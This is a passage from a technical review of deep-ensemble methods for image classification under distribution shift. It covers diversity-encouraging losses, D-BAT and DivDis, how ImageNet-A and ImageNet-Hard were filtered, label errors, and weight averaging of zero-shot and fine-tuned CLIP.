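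Here $\ell$ is log loss and the bracket is the Jensen gap. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary training, a positive $\gamma$ raises the penalty on disagreement, and a value between 0 and −1 lowers it. At −1 the penalty disappears and only the ensemble's loss remains, which is known as joint training. Below −1, the loss rewards disagreement. The other three losses add a separate term for disagreement, based either on the variance of the probabilities for the right class or on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart several probability distributions are.

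Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. Each had four members of one architecture, or three on ImageNet. Their small networks were ResNet-8 and LeNet. Their large ones started at ResNet-18, so almost every network discussed so far would count as large. The table shows how many ensembles ended up more or less accurate than an ordinary deep ensemble, by more than two standard errors:

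| Training encourages | Networks | Better | No clear change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More disagreement | Small | 66 | 7 | 12 |
| More disagreement | Large | 14 | 38 | 82 |
| Less disagreement | Small | 3 | 33 | 46 |
| Less disagreement | Large | 37 | 78 | 40 |

(The paper's main text and its breakdown by method give slightly different totals.) Many of these ensembles differ only in the strength of the extra term, so the counts depend on how extreme the tested strengths were. For small networks, the results also depend on which term is used. Encouraging variance helped in all 20 cases, while one of the Jensen–Shannon terms helped in 10 of 23 and hurt in 11. For large networks, no term helped in more than about a fifth of cases.

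The ImageNet results come from only one ensemble per setting. Three ResNet-18s reached 71.49% accuracy with ordinary training, 71.10% with $\gamma=-0.5$ and 70.16% with $\gamma=-0.9$. Raising the penalty slightly, with $\gamma = 0.1$, gave 71.37%. On CIFAR-10.1, the only naturally shifted set in this part of the study, the CIFAR-10 ensembles showed the same pattern as on ordinary images, so encouraging disagreement lowered accuracy on both.

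### Why confident networks suffer

Suppose two networks each assign 0.99 to the right class of an easy photograph. The ensemble's log loss is 0.01. Neither probability can rise much, so the networks can disagree only if one becomes less confident. If one drops to 0.60, their average falls to 0.795 and the ensemble's log loss rises to 0.23. If both instead assign 0.40 to the right class of a hard photograph, one can rise to 0.60 while the other falls to 0.20. Their average is still 0.40, so the ensemble's loss stays the same.

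Abe and colleagues argue that training for diversity hurts ensembles of large networks because most of their predictions are already confident and correct. An ensemble of ResNet-50s made about 55% of its ImageNet predictions with a confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those were correct. Small networks make fewer confident predictions, so disagreement does less harm and could correct more errors.

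This argument holds only if the extra disagreement falls on images that the ensemble would have classified correctly anyway. Abe and colleagues checked this on the test images where the specially trained members disagreed most. An ordinary ensemble had classified most of those images correctly, for both ResNet-8 and ResNet-18. A training term could avoid adding disagreement on such images only if its designers knew in advance which test images the ensemble would get wrong.

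With $\gamma$ between −1 and 0, the loss above never favours a split on an easy photograph, but it does indirect damage because a weak member can stay weak as long as its partners assign high probability to the right class. Suppose that one network assigns 0.99 to the right class and the other assigns 0.10. Their average is already 0.545, so joint training pushes up the second network's probability less than a fifth as strongly as ordinary training does.

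Abe and colleagues tested this explanation in two further experiments. In one, they trained large networks with squared error, which puts no upper limit on the outputs, so one member can overshoot while another undershoots. Encouraging disagreement improved 12 of these 16 ensembles, as they had predicted. In the other, they used label smoothing, which makes networks less confident. This somewhat reduced the damage from encouraging disagreement, but more disagreement still meant lower accuracy, so this result supports the explanation only weakly.

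### Disagreement that cancels out

Confidence can't be the whole problem, because joint training also harms networks that are not very accurate. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, trained eight kinds of ensemble on ImageNet both ways. Independent training won every time. Four of the eight were:

| Ensemble | Trained independently | Trained jointly |
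|---|---|---|
| Three ResNet-34s | 73.1% | 68.9% |
| Five ResNet-18s | 68.1% | 62.7% |
| Five MobileNet V3-smalls | 67.4% | 57.3% |
| Five SqueezeNets | 56.3% | 42.7% |

SqueezeNet was the least accurate of the eight architectures under both independent and joint training. At most 56% of its independently trained ensemble's predictions could have been both confident and correct, yet joint training hurt SqueezeNet the most. The harm therefore probably didn't come only from making confident, correct predictions worse.

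Jeffares and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call learner collusion. Suppose two networks estimate a quantity whose true value is 10. If both answer 10, they have no diversity. If one answers 13 and the other 7, the average is still 10, but their diversity, measured as variance, is 9. Joint training doesn't penalise such opposite shifts as long as they cancel on the training examples. On a new example the answers might be 13.5 and 7.6, which puts the average off by 0.55. The apparent diversity lowers the training loss but doesn't carry over to new data.

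In the same example with squared error, when $\gamma<-1$, two networks can lower the training loss without limit by moving their predictions further apart in opposite directions. Milder settings keep some penalty on each member's own errors, which may be why they can still help a ResNet-8.

### Choosing from finished networks

Combining different architectures avoids these problems, since each network still trains on its own. In the second part of their study, Abe and colleagues took 304 trained networks, 206 for CIFAR-10 and 98 for ImageNet. They built 1,050 mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, each from networks with similar performance. They had 22 single-architecture ensembles to compare these with on CIFAR-10 but only three on ImageNet, so the evidence on how the two kinds differ comes mostly from CIFAR-10.

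Measured by log loss, mixed ensembles usually did slightly better than uniform ones when the members were equally good on average. But the ensembles with the lowest log loss were those with the best members, even though these members disagreed very little. This held on ordinary images, on CINIC-10 and ImageNetV2, and on ImageNet-C. The results appear as scatter plots, without a number for the average gain from mixing.

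The best ensembles have low diversity partly because of arithmetic. An ensemble's log loss can't be negative, so the Jensen gap can't exceed the members' average loss. Members with an average loss of 0.2 have a gap of at most 0.2, while members with an average loss of 1.5 can have a much larger one. The plots show that, in this pool, moving to stronger members helped more than moving to more varied members of the same strength. Because of this limit on the gap, they don't show that disagreement has stopped being useful among strong networks.

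Abe and colleagues also varied the size of the members directly, training ResNet-18s with between one sixteenth and four times the usual number of channels. Wider members always gave a better ensemble, although their disagreement increased only up to a certain width and then decreased. In random forests, which average many decision trees, the best forest was by contrast the most diverse. The old advice to look for diversity comes largely from methods like random forests.

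However, Wenzel and colleagues got better results from greedy selection than from simply taking the top few networks from a list. Greedy selection uses the ensemble's own validation score, which reflects both the members' strength and their disagreement, so neither needs a separate reward.

Abe and colleagues name an exception to their result. In their review of earlier methods, diversity clearly helped large networks mainly when the method had other data to draw on. This exception covers the 82-model comparison, in which some members had learned from other image collections. It also covers the methods described next, in which all members learn from the same labelled images and additional unlabelled images are used only to make the members disagree.

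### Shortcuts that every member learns

If most training photographs of birds have a blue sky behind them, a network can score well by detecting the sky. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) starts from earlier evidence that networks tend to learn the simplest pattern that predicts the labels and may not learn harder ones that predict them equally well. If so, changing the seed or architecture would help little, because every member would learn the same shortcut and the whole ensemble would fail once it stopped working.

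Teney and colleagues showed this with collages of four small pictures, each enough to predict the label. The pictures were of a handwritten digit, an item of clothing, a house number, and an object from CIFAR-10. They trained 32 ordinary networks at a time and repeated this five times. Every network relied on the digit alone, and none did better than chance when only one of the other pictures was informative.

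Their remedy trains many classifiers together and penalises pairs whose outputs respond to the same changes in the input. For two classifiers $g_1$ and $g_2$ and an image's features $h$, the penalty is the dot product of their gradients,

$$\nabla_h g_1(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_2(h),$$

where each gradient is that of the classifier's highest score. The method needs no images beyond the training set. But the training set can't show which classifier uses the right pattern, so someone must bring in other information to choose one, such as a few labelled images from the new setting. Teney and colleagues state that their paper is not about building ensembles. Their aim is to have a good classifier somewhere in the collection.

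### Training a second network to disagree

D-BAT, short for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training, uses unlabelled images to specify where the members should differ. It comes from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In 95% of the training images the background matches the bird, while in the test images it matches only half the time. With two classes, the method works as follows:

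1. Train a first network on the labelled images in the ordinary way. It will probably rely heavily on the background. Keep it fixed from now on.
2. Start a second network from new random parameters.
3. At each training step, show the second network some labelled images and compute its ordinary loss.
4. Show both networks some unlabelled images and compute a penalty for agreement. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to "land bird", the penalty is

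$$A = -\ln\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big).$$

5. Adjust the second network to reduce its ordinary loss plus $\alpha A$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose an unlabelled image shows a water bird on land, and the first network assigns 0.9 to "land bird" because of the background. If the second network also assigns 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If it assigns 0.1, the penalty is 0.20. The second network can disagree here and still fit the labelled images if it relies on the bird, but not if it relies on the background.

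Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which two cues, say colour and shape, both predict the training labels perfectly. If the first network uses only colour, and the unlabelled data include images whose colour and shape predict different labels, the best second network uses only shape. The proof fails without such images because the two cues then always predict the same label.

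Demanding disagreement can also do harm. If the first network is already right about the unlabelled images, a strong penalty pushes the second towards wrong answers, much the same problem that Abe and colleagues found on ordinary images. Pagliardini and colleagues therefore had to tune $\alpha$ separately for each dataset, with values from 1 down to one millionth. A large network may also meet the demand trivially, by learning to tell the unlabelled images from the labelled ones and disagreeing only on the unlabelled ones.

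### Where disagreement pays

Each ensemble below has two members. In the first three datasets, a false cue predicts the label perfectly in the training images but not in the test images. Office-Home covers 65 kinds of everyday object, and the networks were trained on product pictures and clip art, then tested on photographs. Camelyon17 contains images of tissue that may show cancer, and its test images come from a hospital not included in the training data.

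| Dataset (source of unlabelled images) | Ordinary network | Best D-BAT member | Ordinary ensemble | D-BAT ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits (test source) | 12.3% | 90.2% | – | – |
| Digit with clothing (test source) | 52.9% | 94.8% | – | – |
| Digit with vehicle (test source) | 50.0% | 73.3% | – | – |
| Waterbirds (test source) | 86.0% | 88.7% | 85.8% | 87.5% |
| Office-Home (test source) | 50.4% | 51.1% | 52.0% | 52.7% |
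| Office-Home (artworks) | 51.7% | 51.7% | 53.9% | 54.5% |
| Camelyon17 (test source) | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.9% | 91.9% |
| Camelyon17 (another hospital) | 80.3% | 88.8% | 80.9% | 85.9% |

The gains are very large when the false cue perfectly predicts the label in training. On natural shifts they range from less than a point on Office-Home to 11 points for the Camelyon17 ensemble. Camelyon17 is unusually favourable because, as Miller and colleagues found, networks with the same ordinary accuracy can differ greatly on slides from a new hospital. Finding a better network can therefore improve accuracy a lot. ImageNetV2 offers no such opportunity, because networks with the same ordinary accuracy score about the same on it.

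On Waterbirds and Camelyon17, the better D-BAT member alone beats the average of both members' predictions. This makes sense if the other member relies on the shortcut, since averaging brings in that member's errors. On Office-Home, where no single shortcut dominates, averaging works better.

Pagliardini and colleagues identified the best member by its accuracy on labelled validation images. For Waterbirds and Office-Home, these images came from the same source as the test images, and for Camelyon17 they came from a hospital not used in training. So the method needs unlabelled images from outside the training set, and choosing the best member this way also needs some labelled ones. The ordinary networks had the same validation images but did not use the unlabelled ones. The results table gives only accuracy under shift, so readers can't calculate effective robustness from it, and it doesn't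 include a larger single network.

### Picking one answer instead of averaging

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method that trains one network with two prediction heads on shared features and then selects one head. Training fits both heads to the labelled images and pushes their predictions on unlabelled target images towards statistical independence. A person then labels 16 of the target images on which the heads differ most, and the method keeps the more accurate head.

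They made a harder version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in every training image. The scores below are for worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst:

| Method, with two members or heads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues | 33.4% |
| Ordinary networks, best one chosen with labels | 36.0% |
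| DivDis | 82.4% |

The third row shows that labels alone help little when both networks have learned the same shortcut. A better test of the gradient penalty might use more classifiers, since Teney and colleagues trained up to 96 at once and this comparison used two. Pagliardini and colleagues also found the penalty ineffective with two. They suggest that gradients can point in different directions while the classifiers still use the same information.

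DivDis does less well on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. A rival method reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels, but only 40.6% without them. On Camelyon17, Lee and colleagues report 90.4% for DivDis, against 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled images. They used unlabelled images from the validation hospital, as D-BAT did when it reached 88.8%.

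The two groups disagree about how to measure diversity. Lee and colleagues want the classifiers' answers to be independent, because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on everything while using the same cue. Pagliardini and colleagues reply that exact opposites are sometimes useful. The better measure seems to depend on the unlabelled images. If every unlabelled bird stands on the wrong background, a bird detector and a background detector always give opposite answers, and Lee and colleagues' measure would reject this useful pair. If half the birds stand on the right background, the two detectors' answers are independent, and the measure finds them. Someone with unlabelled photographs from a new source usually doesn't know which case applies.

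### Disagreement without extra images

More recent work tries to make members differ on images unlike the training data without collecting any such images. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) starts with one trained network. The method randomly changes the parameters of a hidden layer, then refits the next layer so that its outputs on a set of ordinary images stay close to the original ones. Repeating this with different random changes gives an ensemble whose members agree on ordinary images and may disagree on others. Building it takes far less computation than building a deep ensemble, though each member must still be run separately from the first changed layer onwards.

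Quint tested the method on CIFAR-10 networks and on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 experiments test whether disagreement reveals unfamiliar images, not whether shifted photographs are classified correctly. Quint also notes that a shift need not increase disagreement, because the correction may work just as well on the new images. Every member keeps most of the original network's parameters, so if the original never learned to detect a cue, the members probably can't detect it either.

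## Photographs that nearly every model gets wrong

On images that every member gets wrong, selecting a member cannot help an ensemble, and averaging rarely does.

Images that every member gets right leave nothing to gain either. If $z$ is the share that all members get wrong and $u$ the share that all get right, the ensemble's accuracy is approximately

$$u + (1-u-z)\,q,$$

where $q$ is the share of the remaining, contested images that the ensemble gets right.

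### How many images are contested

In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) measured these shares on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They trained 13 networks, mostly ResNet-18s, that differed in random seed, learning rate, image order or architecture, among other things. They also chose 11 already trained models to be as different from each other as possible. These included SimCLR, CLIP, a vision transformer, a recurrent network, a network trained to resist adversarial attacks, and one that classifies from small patches of the image.

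| Models | Mean accuracy | "Trivial" (all right) | Contested | "Impossible" (all wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 ResNet-18 variants | 69.1% | 48.2% | 37.5% | 14.3% |
| 11 very different models | 68.9% | 46.0% | 42.5% | 11.5% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because an image counts as "impossible" for the 11 models even if one of them gets it right. Their oracle accuracy is therefore at least 88.5% and probably higher.

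All 13 models failed on about 7,150 of the 50,000 images. If 13 models with 69% accuracy made unrelated errors on equally hard images, they would all fail on about one image in four million. On the images that some models got right and others got wrong, the average model was right 56% of the time. An ensemble that got 70% of those images right would have an overall accuracy of 74.5%, and one that always chose a correct answer when any model gave one would reach 85.7%.

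Meding and colleagues then removed the trivial and impossible images and recalculated kappa. It fell close to zero for many pairs of models, and they conclude that some networks make independent decisions, which the trivial and impossible images had hidden. They say that removing these images does not by itself force kappa down, but some of the fall is automatic. For example, two models with 69% accuracy and a kappa of 0.7, which is typical of the ResNet-18 variants, disagree on 13% of the images. None of those images is trivial or impossible, so they all stay in the smaller set, where they make up 34% of the images. Kappa drops to about 0.31, although neither model has changed.

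An ensemble gains nothing from this, since it has the same disputed images to work with. If two models each get half of the contested images right and their errors on them are unrelated, they dispute about 21% of all images. That is close to the 23% for ResNet-50 and zero-shot ALIGN, so the result is compatible with the 82-model comparison.

People can often tell which images the models will get wrong. Nine observers shown pairs of one trivial and one impossible image identified the harder one 81% of the time. In a second experiment, eight observers described 300 images. The models' mean accuracy was 64% on images with a clear main category and 37% on images without one. It was 61% on objects shown normally and 34% on objects shown very oddly.

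### How many of the failures are label errors

If an image has the wrong label, every model that recognises the object is marked wrong. Meding and colleagues used an earlier check of ImageNet's labels, in which software flagged 5,440 validation images as possible errors for human raters to review. They conclude that label errors only slightly affect the number of impossible images.

Their own figures are consistent with a larger influence. Of the flagged images, 2,643 were contested, which leaves 2,797 that were trivial or impossible. If nearly all of these were impossible, they would make up almost half of the impossible group. The second experiment began with 100 images of each kind, and 57 of each remained after the researchers removed label errors and made the groups equal. About 43 of the 100 images in one group, presumably the impossible one, therefore seem to have had label errors.

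In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) checked by hand the mistakes of a much stronger model, a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters, pretrained on JFT, that reached 89.5% accuracy on ImageNet. It made 676 apparent mistakes on about 20,000 validation images for which other researchers had recorded several acceptable labels. A panel of five reviewed them all and found that 298 (44%) were correct, unclear or the result of a bad label. But about 41% of the remaining 378 mistakes were "major", meaning that a person who knows the classes would find them obviously wrong.

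The same problem affects accuracy on shifted data. When the panel sampled 100 of the model's apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2, 47 were correct answers or had problematic labels. At least for models this accurate, an ensemble therefore has less room to improve on ImageNetV2 than it seems to.

Label problems can also make models look more different than they are. If a photograph shows both a desk and a monitor but its only label is "desk", two models can both be right and only one will be marked correct. Vasudevan and colleagues compared their transformer with Greedy Soups, a weight-averaged model with 90.9% accuracy. Greedy Soups corrected 209 of the transformer's mistakes and apparently made 170 new ones, for a total of 379 disputed images and a kappa of about 0.46. The panel reviewed those 170 answers, along with 28 on images that both models had got wrong in different ways. In 92 of the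 198 cases, the answer was correct or the label was problematic, so at least 64 of the disputes were not genuine.

### How ImageNet-A was filtered

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of photographs meant to be hard for models but not for people. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and ran them through two ResNet-50s. One had been trained further on just those 200 classes, while the other kept its original head and used only the scores for those classes.

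Each network classified ten crops of every picture. The researchers deleted a picture if either network got any crop right, or if either assigned the right class a confidence above 15%. They also limited how often the same confusion could appear, such as a lynx taken for a Persian cat. Finally, they chose clear pictures that showed only one class. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after the first step and 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions. The researchers picked 80 of these by hand.

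The finished set has 7,500 images, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly. Label errors are therefore unlikely to explain most of the models' failures.

### What the filter does to an ensemble

Suppose one member of an ensemble is the ResNet-50 that filtered the images. Its accuracy on them is zero by construction. If its partner has accuracy $a$, exactly one of the two is right whenever the partner is, so

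$$e = a, \qquad e_{\text{ind}} = a, \qquad \kappa = 1 - \frac{e}{e_{\text{ind}}} = 0.$$

Kappa is zero whether the partner is an image-text model or another ResNet-50 with a different seed. Oracle accuracy equals the partner's accuracy, $a$, because a perfect selector would choose the partner every time. To match the partner alone, the average would need a conversion rate of 100%, or slightly less if it gets a few images right that both members get wrong.

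The invented networks A and B from the first section show how misleading this can be. They disagree on 200 of 1,000 images. Only A is right on 120 of these, and only B is right on the other 80. Suppose their ensemble gets 102 of the 120 right and 48 of the 80.

| Test images | Network A | Network B | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 80.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% |
| The 200 that A gets wrong | 0% | 40.0% | 24.0% |
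| The 240 that B gets wrong | 50.0% | 0% | 42.5% |

The ensemble beats both members on the full set and loses to one of them on each filtered set. All three rows describe the same predictions. Someone who saw only the second row would conclude that A is useless and that averaging does harm.

The 15% limit makes averaging even harder. Suppose that, for a photograph of a dragonfly, the partner assigns 0.50 to "dragonfly" and 0.20 to "banana", while the ResNet-50 assigns them 0.10 and 0.70. The averages are 0.30 and 0.45, so the ensemble predicts "banana".

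The accuracies of near-identical networks on ImageNet-A suggest that their mistakes are closely related, even though kappa makes the networks look unrelated. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it got only 2.17% of the images right. On ordinary ImageNet images, figures from Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues imply that a ResNet-50 retrained with a different seed gets about 18% of the first one's failures right. Much of the difference probably comes from the confidence limit and the ten crops, which kept only images that the filter networks got badly wrong. The different source of the photographs may also contribute.

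Ensembles without a ResNet-50 can still make real gains on ImageNet-A. Combining a zero-shot model with a fine-tuned one produces such gains, as the next section describes.

### Accuracy on ImageNet-A since 2019

Hendrycks and colleagues reported the early results. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later reported results for CLIP.

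| Model | ImageNet-A accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 11.4% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Res2Net-152, a modified ResNet | 22.4% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet | 28.2% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
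| CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 47.9% | Huang and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, adapted to the test images | 58.4% | Huang and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 71.3% | Taesiri and colleagues |

These CLIP models date from 2021, so even the highest figure here is not an estimate of what the best models of 2026 can do.

AlexNet does almost as well on ImageNet-A as the new ResNet-50, although its ordinary accuracy is about 20 points lower. Accuracy on ImageNet-A stays near zero for models up to about ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy, then climbs steeply. Taori and colleagues attribute most of this change in slope to the filter. The steep rise is therefore weak evidence that newer models have become robust in some new way.

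Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether different training data would help by pretraining a ResNet-50 on Places365, a large collection of scenes. They chose it because earlier work suggested that such networks learn different features and so might make different errors. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the network scored 1.56%, below the ordinary ResNet-50. This fits the earlier finding that training on ImageNet's labels makes models' errors more alike, though a low score alone doesn't show that the errors are the same.

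Many failures on ImageNet-A seem to depend on how the photograph is framed. Taesiri and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58% just by enlarging each image and cropping to the centre. When they gave the network 36 different crops and counted an image as correct if any crop gave the right answer, accuracy reached 55.7%. Making 36 different random guesses among 200 classes would give 18%. The network can evidently recognise many of these objects given the right crop, but choosing the best crop this way requires knowing the answer.

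ZERO, one of the methods that Huang and colleagues tested, runs a single CLIP ViT-B/16 on many altered versions of each image and takes a vote among the most confident predictions. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 56.1% on ImageNet-A, but only from 66.7% to 68.9% on ordinary ImageNet. So if an ensemble gains eight points on ImageNet-A, the gain may not come from the variety of its members. A fair test would compare the ensemble with its best member run on several views of each image.

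### Filtering against other models

ImageNet-Hard has the same bias as ImageNet-A, but against a different model. Taesiri and colleagues took images from ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, plus some artificially corrupted images. They kept an image only if CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified all 324 zoomed versions of it.

| Model | ImageNet-Hard accuracy |
|---|---|
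| CLIP ViT-L/14, the filter model | 1.9% |
| The same CLIP model at higher resolution | 2.0% |
| AlexNet | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 14.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, trained separately | 15.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 39.0% |

AlexNet beats CLIP on this set, although CLIP's ordinary accuracy is about 19 points higher. An ensemble of CLIP and EfficientNet-L2 would probably do worse here than EfficientNet-L2 alone, but that would be little evidence of how well the two models complement each other on other sets.

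The labels are also a bigger problem than on ImageNet-A. The filter left 13,925 images, and the researchers removed 2,945 of them because their labels were wrong, ambiguous or overlapping, or because they had no recognisable content. They estimate that 14.7% of the remaining 10,980 still have label problems. Counting both groups, roughly a third of the images that CLIP misclassified at every zoom were unsuitable as a test.

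Filtering against several models spreads the bias but doesn't remove it. Vasudevan and colleagues built ImageNet-M from their transformer's major mistakes, keeping the 68 on which at least three of four strong models made a major mistake. They chose models with varied training, including a zero-shot image-text model. The transformer gets none of the 68 right, a model pretrained on Instagram images gets 9, Greedy Soups gets 19 and the zero-shot model gets 24.

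At most one of the four models can be right on any image, so their successes never overlap. Together they are right on 9 + 19 + 24 = 52 images, which gives an oracle accuracy of 76%, more than twice the best model's 35%. A majority vote could never be right on this set, and an average would be right only if the one correct model outweighed the other three. The selection rule alone guarantees that Greedy Soups and the zero-shot model are never right on the same image, so their kappa of −0.45 on this set doesn't show that each specialises in the other's failures.

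Models that weren't used in the filtering give a better idea of how hard the 68 images are. Most of the older ones, from AlexNet to the ResNets, get between 10 and 25 right. The best, a fine-tuned version of the image-text model CoCa, gets 42 right.

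## Combining a zero-shot model with a fine-tuned one

Zero-shot CLIP does better than most ImageNet networks on renditions and sketches, but worse than many of them on ImageNet itself. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet's labels raises its accuracy on ImageNet but removes much of its advantage on renditions and sketches. Several groups have averaged the zero-shot and fine-tuned versions and tested the average and both versions on the same naturally shifted images. The average often beats both versions, but most of its lead over the fine-tuned version comes from the zero-shot one.

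### Why zero-shot CLIP lies above the trend

To classify a photograph, zero-shot CLIP, which learned from captioned web images, encodes a caption such as "a photo of a lemon" for every class and picks the class whose caption fits best. If $g(x)$ is the list of features that CLIP computes from an image $x$, and the columns of a matrix $W$ are the encoded captions, its logits are

$$f(x) = g(x)^\top W.$$

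*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports that a large CLIP model scores 76.6% on ImageNet and 70.5% on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues' linear fit predicts 64.8% on ImageNetV2 for a network with that ImageNet accuracy, so CLIP's effective robustness is 5.7 points. On ImageNet-R, CLIP scores 89.0%, while a ResNet-50 with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy scores about 36%.

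Much of the lead on renditions seems to come from the training images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) sorted part of LAION, a collection of captioned web images, into about 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. CLIP models trained only on the natural images did much worse on renditions than CLIP models trained on the same number of unsorted images, an estimated 8 to 14% of which were renditions. The gap was consistent across scales. The paper also replaced some of the natural images with renditions, and it concludes that performance on renditions depends largely on having renditions in the training data.

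ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are therefore a real shift for a network trained on ImageNet, but much less of one for CLIP. An ensemble can still benefit from a member that handles the new kind of image well. But adding CLIP may not help with images that are rare on the web. Zero-shot CLIP classifies only 28% of one set of satellite photographs correctly, even before any shift.

ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet consist of photographs, so renditions can't explain much of CLIP's lead on them. A plausible reason for the lead is that a network trained on ImageNet can use anything that predicts the labels there, including regularities that a new collection lacks. Zero-shot CLIP never learned these regularities, so their absence doesn't reduce its accuracy.

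### What fine-tuning changes

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP in two ways. One replaces $W$ with a linear head trained on ImageNet and leaves the features unchanged, and the other adjusts all the parameters. Their remedy, shown in the last column below, is to average the zero-shot and fully fine-tuned weights equally.

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | New head only | All parameters | Weight average |
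|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| Mean of the five shifts | 73.4% | 72.6% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

Full fine-tuning adds almost ten points on ImageNet but loses accuracy on four of the five shifts. On ImageNetV2 it gains 6.3 points, but the trend predicts a gain of 10.7, so effective robustness drops from 5.7 points to 1.3. Training only a new head, which leaves CLIP's features unchanged, causes a milder version of the same loss, so overwriting the features can't be the only cause.

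The amount of accuracy lost under distribution shift depends heavily on the learning rate, and is hard to detect from ordinary accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues compared two learning rates with a smaller CLIP model. ImageNet accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8.

### Averaging the weights

Their method, WiSE-FT, combines the zero-shot parameters $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned parameters $\theta_1$ into one network:

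$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share given to the fine-tuned model, and Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than either original. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starts usually gives a network no better than guessing. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from CLIP's parameters, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

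WiSE-FT gained 4 to 6 points under distribution shift and 1.6 points on ImageNet compared with earlier work on fine-tuning CLIP. It also beat both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model on every test set in the table, though its lead over zero-shot CLIP on renditions was only 0.4 points.

The paper reports gains of 1.7 to 23.2 points over fine-tuning on six further shifts, and here the zero-shot scores change the picture:

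| Shifted test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10.2, a similar set | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 |
| Satellite images, worst region | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |
| Video frames (ImageNet-Vid-Robust) | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 |
| Video frames (YTBB-Robust) | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 |

The wildlife row gives macro F1, which counts rare and common species equally, and the other rows give accuracy in per cent. The 23.2-point gain is on YTBB-Robust, where the average is still 6.1 points worse than zero-shot CLIP alone. The wildlife result is better evidence for combining models. CLIP is very weak there, yet including it raises the score by 6.2 points, a gain that can't come simply from adding a stronger model.

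### Averaging the outputs

WiSE-FT makes its predictions with a single network, so it is not an ensemble in the usual sense. But when fine-tuning changes only the head $W$, averaging the two heads gives exactly the same logits as averaging the two models' outputs, because the logits $g(x)^\top W$ are linear in $W$. The same holds approximately for full fine-tuning if the outputs change almost linearly with the parameters between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$.

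In *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024) compared the two kinds of average on a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16. For each kind, they chose the $\alpha$ with the highest accuracy on ordinary validation images.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Weight average | Output average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9% | 70.6% | 73.1% | 72.0% |
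| ImageNet-R | 77.6% | 65.6% | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3% | 45.1% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| ObjectNet | 54.2% | 50.5% | 55.7% | 54.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 50.1% | 36.6% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
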